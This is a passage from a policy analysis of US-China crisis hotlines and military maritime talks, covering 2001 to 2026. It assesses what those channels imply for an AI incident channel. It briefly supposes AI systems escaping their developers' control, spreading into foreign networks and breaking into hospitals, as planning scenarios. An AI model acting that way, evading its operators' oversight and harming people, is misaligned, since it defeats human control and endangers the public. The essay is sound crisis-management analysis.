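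It is less clear what officials above Milley knew about the calls. Christopher Miller, the acting defense secretary in January, remembered only a "perfunctory" exchange about coordinating calls, according to Politico's *Claims that top US general Mark Milley made 'secret' calls*. He also confirmed to CNN that he would not normally have needed to be notified of such a routine call. Milley testified that he told the secretary of state and the White House chief of staff about the January call soon after it ended. Axios could not establish whether anyone at the Pentagon had told Trump or the White House about the October effort.

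The most damaging accusation concerned a remark that, according to *Peril*, Milley made to Li in October: "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." Singman (2021) reported in *Milley confirms he told China he would call ahead of US attack* that Milley later confirmed saying he would probably call, and maintained that Esper had directed the conversation. He told the House that he would never tip off an enemy about an actual plan. Milley may have meant the remark only to make a surprise attack sound absurd. But an offer to call first sounded like a commitment about a future war, whereas "we are not going to attack" described existing policy, which the defense secretary could authorize him to convey. Former officials told CNN that there was almost certainly no transcript, only staff notes, so Milley could not easily show how he had phrased it.

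An American official who reported an AI incident to Beijing could face the same accusations Milley did. Telling a rival that an American model had escaped its developer's control would reveal a weakness, and in an emergency there might be no time to get the clearances Milley obtained. Written authority from the White House, granted in advance, would protect the official better than Milley was protected. Sending the report as a text message would also leave an exact record of what the official said.

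## Taiwan 2022 and the balloon of 2023: contact refused on political grounds

In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims as part of China. According to Freeman and McFarland, neither General Milley, who had reached the PLA before, nor Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin could reach his Chinese counterpart during the visit. Six months later, Austin asked for a call about a Chinese balloon, and Beijing refused and gave its reason publicly.

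Beijing may have been silent on the first morning after the Hainan collision because it lacked facts. That cannot explain its silence over Taiwan, since it had protested against Pelosi's trip beforehand and had time to decide how to react.

### What Beijing cut in August 2022

On 5 August 2022, China's foreign ministry cancelled three military contacts and suspended five kinds of civilian cooperation (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022).

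| Status | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Cancelled (military) | Talks between theatre commanders, who run each side's forces in a region; the Defense Policy Coordination Talks between the two defence ministries; meetings under the MMCA |
| Suspended (civilian) | Repatriation of illegal immigrants; legal assistance in criminal cases; work against transnational crime; counter-narcotics; climate talks |
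| Not on the list | The leaders' hotline; the DTL; ordinary diplomatic contact |

The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *ITOW*, a US Air Force translation of the list, gives the first item as a phone call between the commanders, so Beijing may have cancelled one planned call rather than a series. Even so, the commanders did not speak until September 2024. *China cancels range of US exchanges after slapping sanctions on Pelosi* (Wang, 2022) reported that the ministry, replying to an American suggestion that Beijing had overreacted, called its measures justified and not excessive.

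Drug smuggling and climate change had nothing to do with Pelosi's trip. Beijing presumably suspended cooperation on them because Washington wanted it, which made its loss a penalty. Assigning an AI channel to civilian officials and keeping it separate from the military relationship would not have protected it in 2022, since most of the measures affected civilian work.

The DTL formally stayed open, but the two most senior Americans who used it could not reach anyone. Beijing also damaged the link indirectly by cancelling the Defense Policy Coordination Talks. Under the 2015 annex published by the USC US-China Institute, the two defence ministries were to hold a meeting under those talks to review the past year's calls and discuss "the circumstances of all proposed calls". That meeting would have been the natural place for American officials to ask why nobody had answered in August.

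The effect of the missed calls is less clear. American officials who spoke to Freeman and McFarland compared the events around the visit to "watching two trains on a collision path". Neither government wanted a war, but each thought it was entitled to act as it did. Pelosi's visit and the Chinese military exercises around Taiwan that followed it were both deliberate, so Austin could not have explained the visit away as a misunderstanding. A call might still have helped with narrower matters, such as keeping ships and aircraft apart during the exercises. No collision happened, so the missed calls did no known harm.

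### The call about the balloon

In early February 2023 the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon that had spent several days crossing the continental United States. Austin then asked to speak to China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, over the DTL, but Wei declined. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Wei's ministry confirmed the refusal and said the United States had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for a dialogue. The Pentagon regretted losing a chance to talk before the affair grew into a diplomatic dispute. Freeman and McFarland add that American officials had understood the link to be set up for exactly this sort of event.

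Wei had no general objection to talking to Austin. The two men had met in Siem Reap, Cambodia, on 22 November 2022, less than four months after the Taiwan measures, at a gathering of the region's defence ministers. Wei knew the date of that meeting in advance and could prepare for it. Austin's call came without such notice, just after American forces had shot down the balloon. If Wei had taken it, he would have had to either explain the balloon or repeat a protest that the ministry could make more forcefully by refusing the call.

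Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave The Christian Science Monitor another explanation. He said the impulse in the Chinese system is "to not be blamed for a mistake", and that no one wants to carry bad news to the top. That may well be true of the days before the balloon came down, when someone in China would have had to report that it had gone where it would cause trouble. It is less convincing for the refusal itself, because a ministry doesn't announce a refusal and give a reason until someone with authority has decided the matter.

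The most useful message would have been one from China before the balloon reached American airspace. Whether or not China meant it to go there, the balloon's operators knew what it carried and how well they could steer it, while the Americans had to guess. An AI system that left its operators' control and turned up in another country's networks would create the same imbalance, and the government that had the facts would also have to explain what happened.

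### The Chinese case against answering

Freeman and McFarland sum up Beijing's view of hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders", meaning that the protection encourages risk-taking. Beijing wants American ships and surveillance aircraft to stop operating close to China's coast. An accident there can harm the United States, as the Hainan collision did. If a dependable hotline let the two governments settle such accidents quickly, American commanders would have less to fear from them and might go closer or more often. By agreeing to the hotline, Beijing would have helped make those operations safer for the United States.

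Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, attributes this fear to China's leaders. In a passage quoted by China Brief, he writes that they worry effective hotlines "could actually embolden perceived American military provocations", and he names close-range surveillance in particular. Hu Bo, who directs a centre for maritime strategy at Peking University, argues more broadly that great powers use crisis management both to prevent incidents and to limit the adversary with little effort while keeping their own forces free to act. On this view, an American offer of a hotline is partly an attempt to keep operating near China at lower risk.

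A related objection is that answering implies acceptance. Two governments that regularly discuss how their aircraft should pass each other safely have in effect agreed that the aircraft will be there. Freeman and McFarland report that Beijing regards codes of conduct as legitimising the operations it is trying to stop. A commentary in China-US Focus describes the same gap, with Washington prioritising crisis management and Beijing prioritising crisis prevention. For Beijing, prevention means removing the cause. Hu Yumin and Ma Yingjie, of the PLA's National Defense University, therefore doubt that such measures can address the "deeper or more fundamental contradictions" between the two countries.

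Chinese authors also stress that the two sides are unequal. Hu contends that Washington and Moscow were militarily balanced during the Cold War, while China is weaker than the United States and so cannot safely be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University writes that Beijing values secrecy and prioritizes building its ability to retaliate over reassurance. A government in that position has few ways to put pressure on American operations near its coast without risking a fight, and withholding contact is one of them. Wang Xue, cited earlier on deliberate refusals, thinks the pressure can help "to prevent accidental escalation", presumably because an adversary who cannot count on a quick explanation will be more careful.

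Besides refusing contact, Beijing held exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 and imposed sanctions on Pelosi and her family. Exercises cost money and can go wrong, whereas leaving a call unanswered costs almost nothing, and Beijing can start answering again the next day.

These scholars do not reject all contact. Hu has called for a hotline between the two countries' theatre commands, and Liu Mei, another Chinese scholar, has proposed one between their coast guards. They mainly object to the idea that a hotline can replace a change in American behaviour.

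### The American reply

Michael Green, who advised two American presidents on Asia, told The Christian Science Monitor that Beijing does not want "to make it easy for us to do what we are already doing". The words "already doing" suggest a reply to the seat-belt argument, because the flights take place with or without a hotline. American surveillance flights resumed, for example, less than four weeks after the Hainan crew came home, although the two governments had done nothing to make contact more dependable.

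That evidence shows only that one bad experience of silence did not stop the flights, whereas the Chinese worry is that a line that worked well would lead to more of them. The worry is reasonable in theory, but neither side has produced data to confirm or dismiss it, and nobody seems to have measured whether better communication changes how close American aircraft fly.

A second American argument is that silence endangers both countries. Cha called it worrying that Beijing rejected channels "that could help prevent something dangerous from spinning out of control". A collision could kill pilots from either country, and a crisis that neither leadership could stop would hurt both. Green nonetheless suspects that the Chinese want the Americans "anxious and nervous". Cha doubts that Beijing is deliberately using unpredictability as a deterrent, so the American critics disagree about Beijing's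 aims.

American officials like to compare China with Russia. In the same month as the balloon, the White House told the Kremlin about President Biden's unannounced trip to Kyiv a few hours before he left Washington, even though US–Russian relations were about as bad as they had been in decades. The comparison is fair on willingness to talk, but the Kyiv message was a short factual notice of a planned trip, and Moscow did not have to admit or explain anything to receive it.

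The seat-belt argument also fits the balloon case poorly. The balloon was a Chinese craft in American airspace, so a call would not have made any American operation near China safer. Beijing's refusal looks like a protest against the shoot-down, perhaps combined with a wish to avoid awkward questions, and the general theory adds little to that explanation.

### Accidents that neither side intended

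The Chinese objections can apply to accidents too. Neither pilot near Hainan meant to collide, but the collision happened on a flight that Beijing wanted to end, and the argument over the flight overshadowed the accident. If an American drone swarm malfunctioned and strayed in the South China Sea, Beijing would likewise want to discuss why the swarm was there before discussing the malfunction.

These political grounds for refusing contact would not apply if criminals stole an AI model, or if an AI agent of unknown origin broke into hospitals in both countries. Taking the call would not legitimise a patrol or concede anything about Taiwan or the South China Sea. A government that refused the call would also be turning away information about a danger to its own people.

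One form of the seat-belt argument might survive, in which a government lets its developers take greater risks because it expects the other side to help contain the results. This worry seems weaker than the original, because a warning to Beijing would not reduce the damage at home. However, Chinese and American officials could disagree about which AI systems are too risky to run. In an interview by Mishra (2024), in *China*, Zhao says that differing views of what counts as risky military behaviour are a major reason for China's reluctance to engage. A call about an AI failure could turn into a similar argument, with one side asking for technical details and the other asking why anyone had built the system.

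A shared interest does not guarantee that Beijing will answer. Both countries gain from stopping drug traffickers, but Beijing suspended counter-narcotics cooperation anyway. A few months without those meetings did little visible harm to China, whereas ignoring a warning about software spreading through its own networks could do harm within hours. Zhao says Beijing typically prefers private, direct contact when it is genuinely worried about escalation, which matches its behaviour in 2020. An AI channel is therefore most likely to work when the danger to China is immediate and obvious. It would be less dependable early in an incident, when a warning is most useful but the threat still looks like an American problem.

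China Brief advises Washington to treat an unanswered call as a sign that Beijing sees no immediate threat of escalation. That inference was already doubtful in August 2022, when the exercises around Taiwan carried obvious risks, although Chinese leaders may have believed they had those risks under control. It would be less reliable in an AI incident, since Beijing's silence might mean only that it had not yet found the problem.

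### From Woodside to the unsigned memorandum

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restore the military talks when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The two militaries then gradually resumed contact, with one interruption.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2023 | General Charles Brown, Milley's successor, holds a video call with General Liu Zhenli, head of the PLA's Joint Staff Department |
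| January 2024 | Defence officials hold policy talks at the Pentagon |
| 31 May 2024 | Austin meets Dong Jun, the new Chinese defence minister, in Singapore |
| September 2024 | The theatre commanders speak by video and later meet in Hawaii; the two sides also hold defence policy talks in Beijing |
| November 2024 | Dong declines to meet Austin |
| November 2025 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announces new military channels |
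| September 2026 | The two militaries agree to sign a memorandum on crisis communication |
| 2–3 November 2026 | A working group on crisis communication meets in Washington |

The December 2023 video call, described in the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*, came more than 16 months after the August 2022 list. Austin and Dong's hour-long meeting in Singapore was the first substantive face-to-face meeting between the two countries' defence chiefs in 18 months, according to Teng and Abbugao (2024). The previous one was in Siem Reap. Austin said in Singapore that calls between the theatre commanders would resume "in the coming months", and he welcomed plans for a working group on crisis communications by the end of the year.

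Contact between theater commanders was among the last to resume. Admiral Samuel Paparo of US Indo-Pacific Command and General Wu Yanan of the PLA's Southern Theater Command, which covers the South China Sea, spoke in September 2024, 25 months after Beijing cancelled contact at their level. Later that month Wu went to a conference in Hawaii. Wong reported in the South China Morning Post that this was the first time since the cut-off that the PLA had sent the holder of his post to the United States. Contact at this level has the most practical use in an accident because these officers command the ships and aircraft that would be involved in a collision.

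After Woodside, the South China Morning Post carried a warning that the contacts could end again if relations became tense. They faltered a year later, when Dong refused to see Austin. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) described this as the first breakdown in the talks in a year. Other meetings went ahead in 2025, but Politico, quoted by The Watch, judged that the talks had not produced "a reliable crisis communications link" for senior leaders or for forces at sea and in the air.

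Freeman and McFarland were equally unimpressed by Hegseth's announcement, which they called a ritual. They think Beijing tends to cut contact in a crisis, and that it negotiates over crisis communications afterwards because the talks help repair relations. The 1998 leaders' hotline came out of talks that followed the 1996 Taiwan Strait confrontation. If Freeman and McFarland are right, a new agreement is better evidence of the state of relations when the two sides make it than of who will answer in the next emergency.

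The effort picked up again in the summer of 2026. On 23 July Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, received Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister. Robson (2026) described this and other contacts as signs of a renewed attempt to improve military communication. The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026), published days before Xi's state visit to Washington, reported that the two sides were discussing better channels. After the visit they announced that their militaries would sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible" (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

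By early December neither government appeared to have announced a signing or published a text. The working group discussed "additional channels" for managing crises at its fourth meeting, in November, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). A Pentagon director for China and a PLA senior colonel led the two sides. On 13 November, when a reporter asked about military contacts, China's defence ministry spokesperson mentioned the meeting but no memorandum, according to Xinhua's *Chinese and U.S. Defense Establishments Maintain Coordination on Dialogues at Different Levels* (2026).

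Two days later the document was still under negotiation. *The US and China Prepare a Memorandum to Prevent Military Incidents* (Tserkovny, 2026), a Russian summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post, attributed the slow progress to disagreements inside the American administration. The latest delay may therefore have come from Washington, although the Pentagon is usually described as eager and the PLA as reluctant. The negotiators hoped to finish in time for Xi's meeting with President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of that meeting, China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the memorandum.

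The two governments have disclosed almost nothing about the memorandum except its subject. ABC News noted that the one-page Chinese statement after the September summit gave few details. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, nonetheless saw the summit's emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

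A useful test for the text, once it appears, is whether it would have changed anything in February 2023. The existing annex on DTL calls is voluntary and lets the side that receives a request decline it, so Wei could refuse Austin without breaking it. Another memorandum on the same terms would leave the next defence minister just as free to refuse, however good the equipment.

### Channels that are worth less to refuse

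Any effort to insulate a channel from politics must account for what Beijing gained by refusing contact. Refusing let Beijing make a protest that everyone noticed while giving up almost nothing, and it spared Wei a difficult conversation. Better encryption or a faster connection would not have changed either incentive.

China's use of its other hotlines also tends to depend on its relations with the government at the other end. China Brief reports that Beijing agreed to a naval hotline with Vietnam when relations were good, and did not answer calls from the Philippines when relations were bad. Zhao gives the example of a high-level line between Beijing and Taipei, opened in 2015 under a Taiwanese president whom Beijing liked. After Tsai Ing-wen, whom Beijing liked less, took office in 2016, Beijing suspended the line just as the risk of misunderstanding rose.

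The exception is the border with India, where at least six hotlines connect local Chinese and Indian commanders. China Brief describes them as the only Chinese lines that work for immediate crisis management. They probably work because the officers on both sides have troops within reach of each other and would suffer first from a misunderstanding. Goodwill doesn't explain it, since the two armies have clashed on that border several times. The calls are also local and get little publicity, so leaving one unanswered would be an ineffective protest.

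Zhao cites reports that defence calls from Washington to Beijing go first to an office in Zhongnanhai, the Chinese leadership's compound, which decides which military body should receive them. If so, a call about an accident is a political matter before it reaches the military. Zhao contrasts this with a line for satellite warnings, which lets an American military space centre bypass the foreign ministry and the embassies to tell its Chinese counterpart that two objects may collide. Satellite warnings do not involve demands for an apology or disputes over maritime territory. They are the nearest existing model for notifying the other side of an AI incident, although Zhao does not say what happened to the line during the break in contact of 2022 and 2023.

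Freeman and McFarland look further back, to the regular talks that American and Chinese diplomats began in the 1950s, when Washington did not recognise the government in Beijing and Eisenhower was threatening it with nuclear weapons. The meetings were reportedly little more than organised shouting matches, but the two governments quietly continued them for years, and they get some credit for reducing the risk of war at several points. They were too slow to serve as an emergency line. Their value was that neither side could draw much attention by walking out.

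The planned memorandum and the AI channel have the opposite problem, because both came out of the same well-publicised summit. In Shenzhen, Xi praised cooperation on counter-narcotics and the repatriation of migrants, two of the areas he had suspended in 2022, and then warned Trump to avoid "major disruptions" over Taiwan. Another crisis over the island would give Beijing the same reasons to cut contact it had after Pelosi's visit, and a channel both leaders had celebrated would be an obvious target.

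## The maritime safety talks: regular contact between naval officers since 1998

US and Chinese officers have met under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) since 1998, with some long gaps, to review close encounters between their ships and aircraft. These meetings get far less publicity than a summit or a hotline. Godek and Elmgren argue from such precedents that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

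Either government could leave the 1998 maritime safety agreement on three months' notice, and neither has. But the meetings have stopped more than once, and in 2022 Beijing cancelled them in a dispute over Taiwan.

### How the meetings work

Since 2024 the two militaries have held one working group each spring in one country and a second each autumn in the other, alongside the annual session. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, Major General Jay Bargeron, a Marine who directed the command's strategic planning, led the American delegation to the November 2024 session in Qingdao. Rear Admiral Wang Qiang, assistant to the chief of staff at the Chinese navy's headquarters, led the Chinese delegation. Bargeron brought people from the Pacific Fleet, the Pacific Air Forces and the Coast Guard, and Wang brought people from the Chinese navy and air force.

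The working groups review recent encounters and discuss safer practices. At the annual session, the two sides then review the groups' work and plan the next year's meetings. In November 2025 the officers discussed "typical cases" at sea and in the air and assessed how both sides had applied the agreed rules, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025).

The 1998 agreement between the U.S. Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense requires consensus on the agenda, so either side can keep an item off it. The heads of delegation sign a summary in both languages, which they may release, and the rest stays private. The published statements are brief and vary little from year to year. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an officer has ever conceded at the talks that a pilot flew too close.

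The MMCA had no detailed rules for encounters for its first 16 years. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, updated to January 2015, describes the original agreement as an arrangement for "talk about talking".

### Rules for ships and aircraft that meet

The Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a forum of the region's navies, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) in Qingdao in April 2014. China's navy had blocked it two years earlier. Reuters, in a report carried by gCaptain, likened a draft it had obtained to a handbook. The draft listed English terms for ships to use with one another and specified when to fire green, yellow and red flares. It also stated that the code was not legally binding.

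That November, the United States and China announced two memoranda of their own. One covers notice of major military activities, and an annex added later sets out the procedure for Defense Telephone Link (DTL) calls. The other, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior for Safety* (2014), covers encounters between ships and aircraft. It cites CUES and the international collision regulations, which already applied to both navies. The first version had rules only for ships, and the two sides added an annex on aircraft in September 2015.

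Suppose an American destroyer and a Chinese frigate are on crossing courses in the South China Sea. An officer on the destroyer's bridge calls the frigate on the open marine radio channel that ships normally monitor and identifies his ship. He uses standard English phrases to say what he is about to do, such as hold his course or turn to starboard. The Chinese officer acknowledges the message and states his intention. The collision regulations generally require a ship to keep clear of another crossing from its right, so the officers mainly have to confirm that both are following this rule.

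The exchange can be over in a minute or two because each captain already has authority over his ship's course and speed and doesn't need clearance from his capital. A call on the DTL takes far longer to arrange, partly because the people on it speak for their governments.

The radio is useful only if the other crew wants to cooperate. In February 2011 the commander of the US 7th Fleet said that Chinese warships ignored ship-to-ship calls in Asia, although they made such contact during anti-piracy patrols in the Gulf of Aden. The Chinese crews evidently knew how to use the radio, so the difference was probably that Beijing did not object to American ships off Somalia.

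His complaint predates the code, but later incidents in the air were no better. A Pentagon image published by Flying magazine shows a Chinese fighter that came within 40 feet of an American aircraft over the South China Sea. When the American operator radioed the fighter, its pilot replied with an expletive.

The air annex leaves pilots considerable discretion. CIMSEC's *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law* points out that the annex encourages active communication but specifies that pilots have no obligation to communicate. It also objects to the annex saying that pilots "should" follow the international convention on civil aviation, when the law already requires both countries to fly with due regard for other aircraft. Even so, the rules gave the MMCA meetings an agreed text to use when reviewing encounters. Officers can now ask whether a particular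 approach followed that text, which is a narrower question than whether it was provocative.

### Meetings held and meetings missed

These are the main turning points in the record:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 1998 | The two defence ministries sign the agreement |
| April 2001 | Beijing refuses to discuss the Hainan collision under it |
| Early 2005 | Officials open a separate policy dialogue to end an impasse in the talks |
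| Autumn 2006 | The two navies hold their first joint search-and-rescue exercise under the agreement |
| 2007 | No working group or annual meeting takes place |
| February 2008 | The annual meeting resumes in Qingdao, and China seeks to amend the agreement |
| October 2010 | Delegations meet in Honolulu |
| 2011 | A working group meets in Qingdao in August, but there is no annual meeting |
| September 2012 | The annual meeting takes place |
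| August 2022 | Beijing cancels the meetings after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan |
| April and November 2024 | The talks resume in Honolulu and Qingdao |
| April and November 2025 | Sessions take place in Shanghai and Hawaii |
| May and November 2026 | Sessions take place in Hawaii and Shanghai |

The missed meetings had different causes. The 2007 gap followed years of disagreement about what the talks were for, and the Congressional Research Service gives no reason for the missing 2011 annual meeting. The 2022 cancellation was openly political, but the talks may already have been faltering. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the annual report of the U.S. Department of War (formerly Defense), lists the MMCA among exchanges that resumed in 2024 after lying dormant "since 2020 or earlier". That phrase covers several exchanges, so it does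 not date the last MMCA session before the break.

The most recent session ran from 18 to 20 November 2026 in Shanghai. The officers reviewed a year of encounters under the 2014 rules and discussed further safety measures. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) reported that they also agreed on the agenda for 2027, while China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) mentioned only an exchange of ideas about it. According to the Chinese navy's account in The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*, the two sides agreed at the previous working group meeting, in Hawaii in May, that good communication helps front-line troops work more professionally.

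### Safety at sea or the right to be there

The United States already had a model for such talks. In March 1968 it proposed discussions with the Soviet Union about naval incidents, and the Soviets accepted in November 1970. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the 1972 Moscow summit, as FAS recounts. The agreement contained rules of conduct from the start, including a ban on simulated attacks against the other side's ships. The two navies met each year to review how it was working.

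Randy Schriver, who handled China policy at the Pentagon and later at the State Department, said that the MMCA would have had the same name as the US–Soviet agreement, but American officials wanted to avoid Cold War connotations. The circumstances were different, though. The American and Soviet navies both operated around the world and wanted to continue, so they could discuss how ships should behave without settling where they should be. China, by contrast, wanted the United States to end its surveillance near the Chinese coast.

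Much of the argument concerns the exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast in which a country controls fishing and other resources. China objects to American military activity in its zone, while the United States regards those waters as open to foreign navies. In 2008 the Chinese delegation tried to bring policy differences into the MMCA meetings, but the Americans refused. In Honolulu in October 2010, the American officers raised several incidents they considered dangerous, and the Chinese officers replied with complaints about American reconnaissance. The Chinese officers also rejected the possibility of an accident and argued that any collision would be the fault of the United States for being there.

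The same dispute came up in the negotiations over the 2014 memoranda. A Pentagon spokesman told Reuters, in a report carried by the Lincoln Daily News, that China had raised the issue of "restricting U.S. operations in international airspace" and that Washington opposed any such limits. The negotiators reached agreement by leaving the dispute unresolved. The Congressional Research Service notes that the rules of behaviour do not prejudice either side's position on military activities in the economic zone.

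Some Americans wanted to go further and copy the 1972 agreement. Admiral Timothy Keating proposed this in 2007, before he took over Pacific Command, and a retired rear admiral argued in 2009 that such an agreement might compel China's top leaders to agree to avoid collisions. Schriver thought another agreement would add little because he believed the PLA did not want officers at sea to settle safety questions among themselves under agreed rules. Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, objected that a special agreement would set China's navy apart when every navy ought to follow the same rules, and would cast US–China relations as a new version of US–Soviet relations.

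Schriver's judgement fits the meetings of 2008 and 2010 well, but it may fit less well as China's navy travels farther. Chinese ships operated in the American economic zones off Hawaii and Guam in 2012. In 2014 China sent a surveillance ship to watch a large American-led exercise near Hawaii in which its own navy was taking part. A navy that does this has more reason to want the sort of bargain Moscow made in 1972. Beijing nonetheless still objects to American patrols.

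### What the intercept figures can prove

On 17 October 2023 the Pentagon declassified a count of more than 180 dangerous Chinese intercepts of American aircraft over the South and East China Seas in two years. That was more than in the previous decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Lives Are at Risk'*. The Pentagon's 2025 report gives no comparable count for later years in its account of defence contacts with China, and it warns that the two forces will increasingly operate close together.

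Beijing's cancellation of the MMCA meetings cannot have started the surge in intercepts, because the two-year count begins around October 2021, some ten months before the cancellation. If intercepts had fallen steeply once the officers met again in April 2024, the case for linking the surge to the break in the talks would be stronger.

The Pentagon also described the intercepts as part of a "centralized and concerted campaign" to force a change in American behaviour. Pilots carrying out such a campaign would not stop just because colleagues had explained the safety rules to them. The leaders who had ordered it could call it off, and they also decide whether the meetings take place. After the summit at Woodside in November 2023, a Chinese decision to improve relations could have both reduced the intercepts and revived the talks, without either affecting the other.

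The raw numbers also depend on how many flights the United States makes and which intercepts the Pentagon classifies as risky. A rate per flight, using one definition of risky throughout, would be better evidence, but it still could not separate the effect of the talks from that of the warmer relations that allowed them.

### Whether technical meetings survive better than calls at the top

The clearest comparison comes from November 2024, when China refused a meeting with Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin but Bargeron's delegation held its full programme of meetings in Qingdao from 6 to 8 November. Late in the year, China also ignored a request for a call from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The talks continued in 2025. Reuters reported that the April session was the first working-level military meeting of President Trump's second term. The November session went ahead after several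 months of trade tensions.

In August 2022, however, Beijing cancelled the MMCA meetings while leaving the leaders' hotline and the DTL formally in place. This comparison somewhat understates how durable the meetings were, since a hotline has no scheduled sessions to cancel and can go unanswered for years without anyone declaring it closed. Still, their narrow technical subject did not protect the meetings once Beijing wanted to punish Washington over Taiwan.

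One likely reason is that the two militaries have different ideas of what such contact is for. The Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, found in 1999 that Washington started with low-level contact in the hope of building understanding, while the PLA wanted agreement on strategic questions before practical activities. The PLA treated the military relationship as "a political undertaking for strategic reasons". Chinese statements still present the talks this way. Both accounts of the Shanghai session describe its purpose as implementing the consensus reached by the two heads of state. If officers meet because their leaders have agreed, they lose their reason to meet when the leaders have a serious quarrel.

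The Pentagon judged in its 2025 report that China valued working-level engagement in 2024 as a way to gauge American intentions and influence American behaviour. In an ordinary dispute, Beijing also gains less by cancelling a meeting between two-star officers than by refusing contact with the defence secretary, because the cancellation attracts little notice. In August 2022, however, it was drawing up a long public list of penalties and lost almost nothing by adding one more cancelled meeting. The MMCA has held up better than top-level contact under moderate strain, but no better in a crisis over Taiwan.

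### What a familiar officer can and cannot do

Admiral Joseph Prueher visited China in December 1997 as head of US Pacific Command, a month before the MMCA was signed. A Chinese naval officer asked what he had been thinking during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. "I remember wishing I had your telephone number," Prueher replied. By April 2001 he was ambassador in Beijing and knew whom to call, but nobody answered the phone in the first hours after the Hainan collision.

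The Congressional Research Service concludes that personal ties were not useful in crises. That is a little too sweeping. Prueher's acquaintance with two of Jiang Zemin's aides helped him once Beijing was ready to negotiate, although it could not make Beijing ready any sooner.

Working-level contact does more to improve a conversation than to get one started. Officers who have reviewed dozens of intercepts together know which facts to ask for, such as each aircraft's position, speed and course. They can also tell their superiors whether an approach was routine harassment or something new, which could matter a great deal if those superiors suspect an attack. In June 2024 the two defence establishments held a first working group on terms and translations, to reduce misunderstandings of key defence vocabulary. Interpreters on an emergency call would benefit from that work even if nobody who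 did it was on the line.

Such preparation is slow. The 1998 agreement listed search and rescue as a possible subject for discussion, and the two navies held their first joint exercise eight years later. They had not yet held one when the Chinese pilot Wang Wei went missing in 2001.

The officers at these meetings also have little authority in an emergency. Bargeron and Wang could recommend safer distances between aircraft, but they could not have apologised for a collision, released a detained crew or suspended surveillance flights. They were senior staff officers who met on fixed dates, so neither would necessarily have been on duty when something went wrong. A special meeting needs both sides' consent, and in 2001 Beijing refused to use the agreement.

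The ship's captain on the radio is in the opposite position. He may never have met the other captain and can promise nothing about his government's policy, but he can turn his ship. In an AI incident, the nearest equivalent would be the engineers running the system, who could say which model was involved, what it had access to and whether their attempt to shut it down had worked. Unlike a captain, whose command gives him the authority to use the radio, the engineers would need permission in advance to speak to a foreign government.

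## Civilian channels for cyberattacks and disease outbreaks

Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run an AI incident channel. They accept that political shocks can disrupt any US–China channel, but they think military institutions may be especially vulnerable. Beijing's penalties of August 2022 fit that view poorly, because they hit both military and civilian contacts.

Two older cases give a fuller test. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to set up a cybercrime hotline, along with regular meetings of ministers. In January 2020, the heads of the two countries' disease-control agencies, who already knew each other, talked by phone as a new virus spread in Wuhan.

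### The bargain of September 2015

An earlier attempt at cyber cooperation had failed. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies to steal trade secrets. Beijing denied the charges and suspended a joint working group on cyber issues. A senior US security official said that police cooperation against cybercrime had since stopped as well, according to Reuters' *China cyber crime cooperation stalls after US hacking charges*.

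China promised in 2015 to end state support for commercial hacking after the United States threatened a "significant sanctions package", according to a senior US official cited by Voice of America (2016). The two presidents agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies, and that each would answer the other's requests for help against malicious cyber activity. Ministers would meet twice a year to review the responses. The White House fact sheet, quoted in emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red CyberPhone*, describes the agreement's hotline as a way to escalate problems with those requests, which made it more a channel for complaints than for urgent warnings. The agreement did not cover spying for national security, as CyberScoop's *U.S. moves ahead on anti-cybercrime cooperation with Chinese* points out.

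Attorney General Loretta Lynch and Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson led the American side, and their counterpart was Guo Shengkun, who ran China's national police, the Ministry of Public Security. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015) lists the other participants. The Americans brought people from the State Department, the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies. Guo brought officials from several ministries, the internet regulator, the Ministry of State Security (China's civilian intelligence service) and a Communist Party committee on political and legal affairs. None of these bodies belonged to the armed forces, but several were close to the centre of political power.

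### A hotline with no known emergency call

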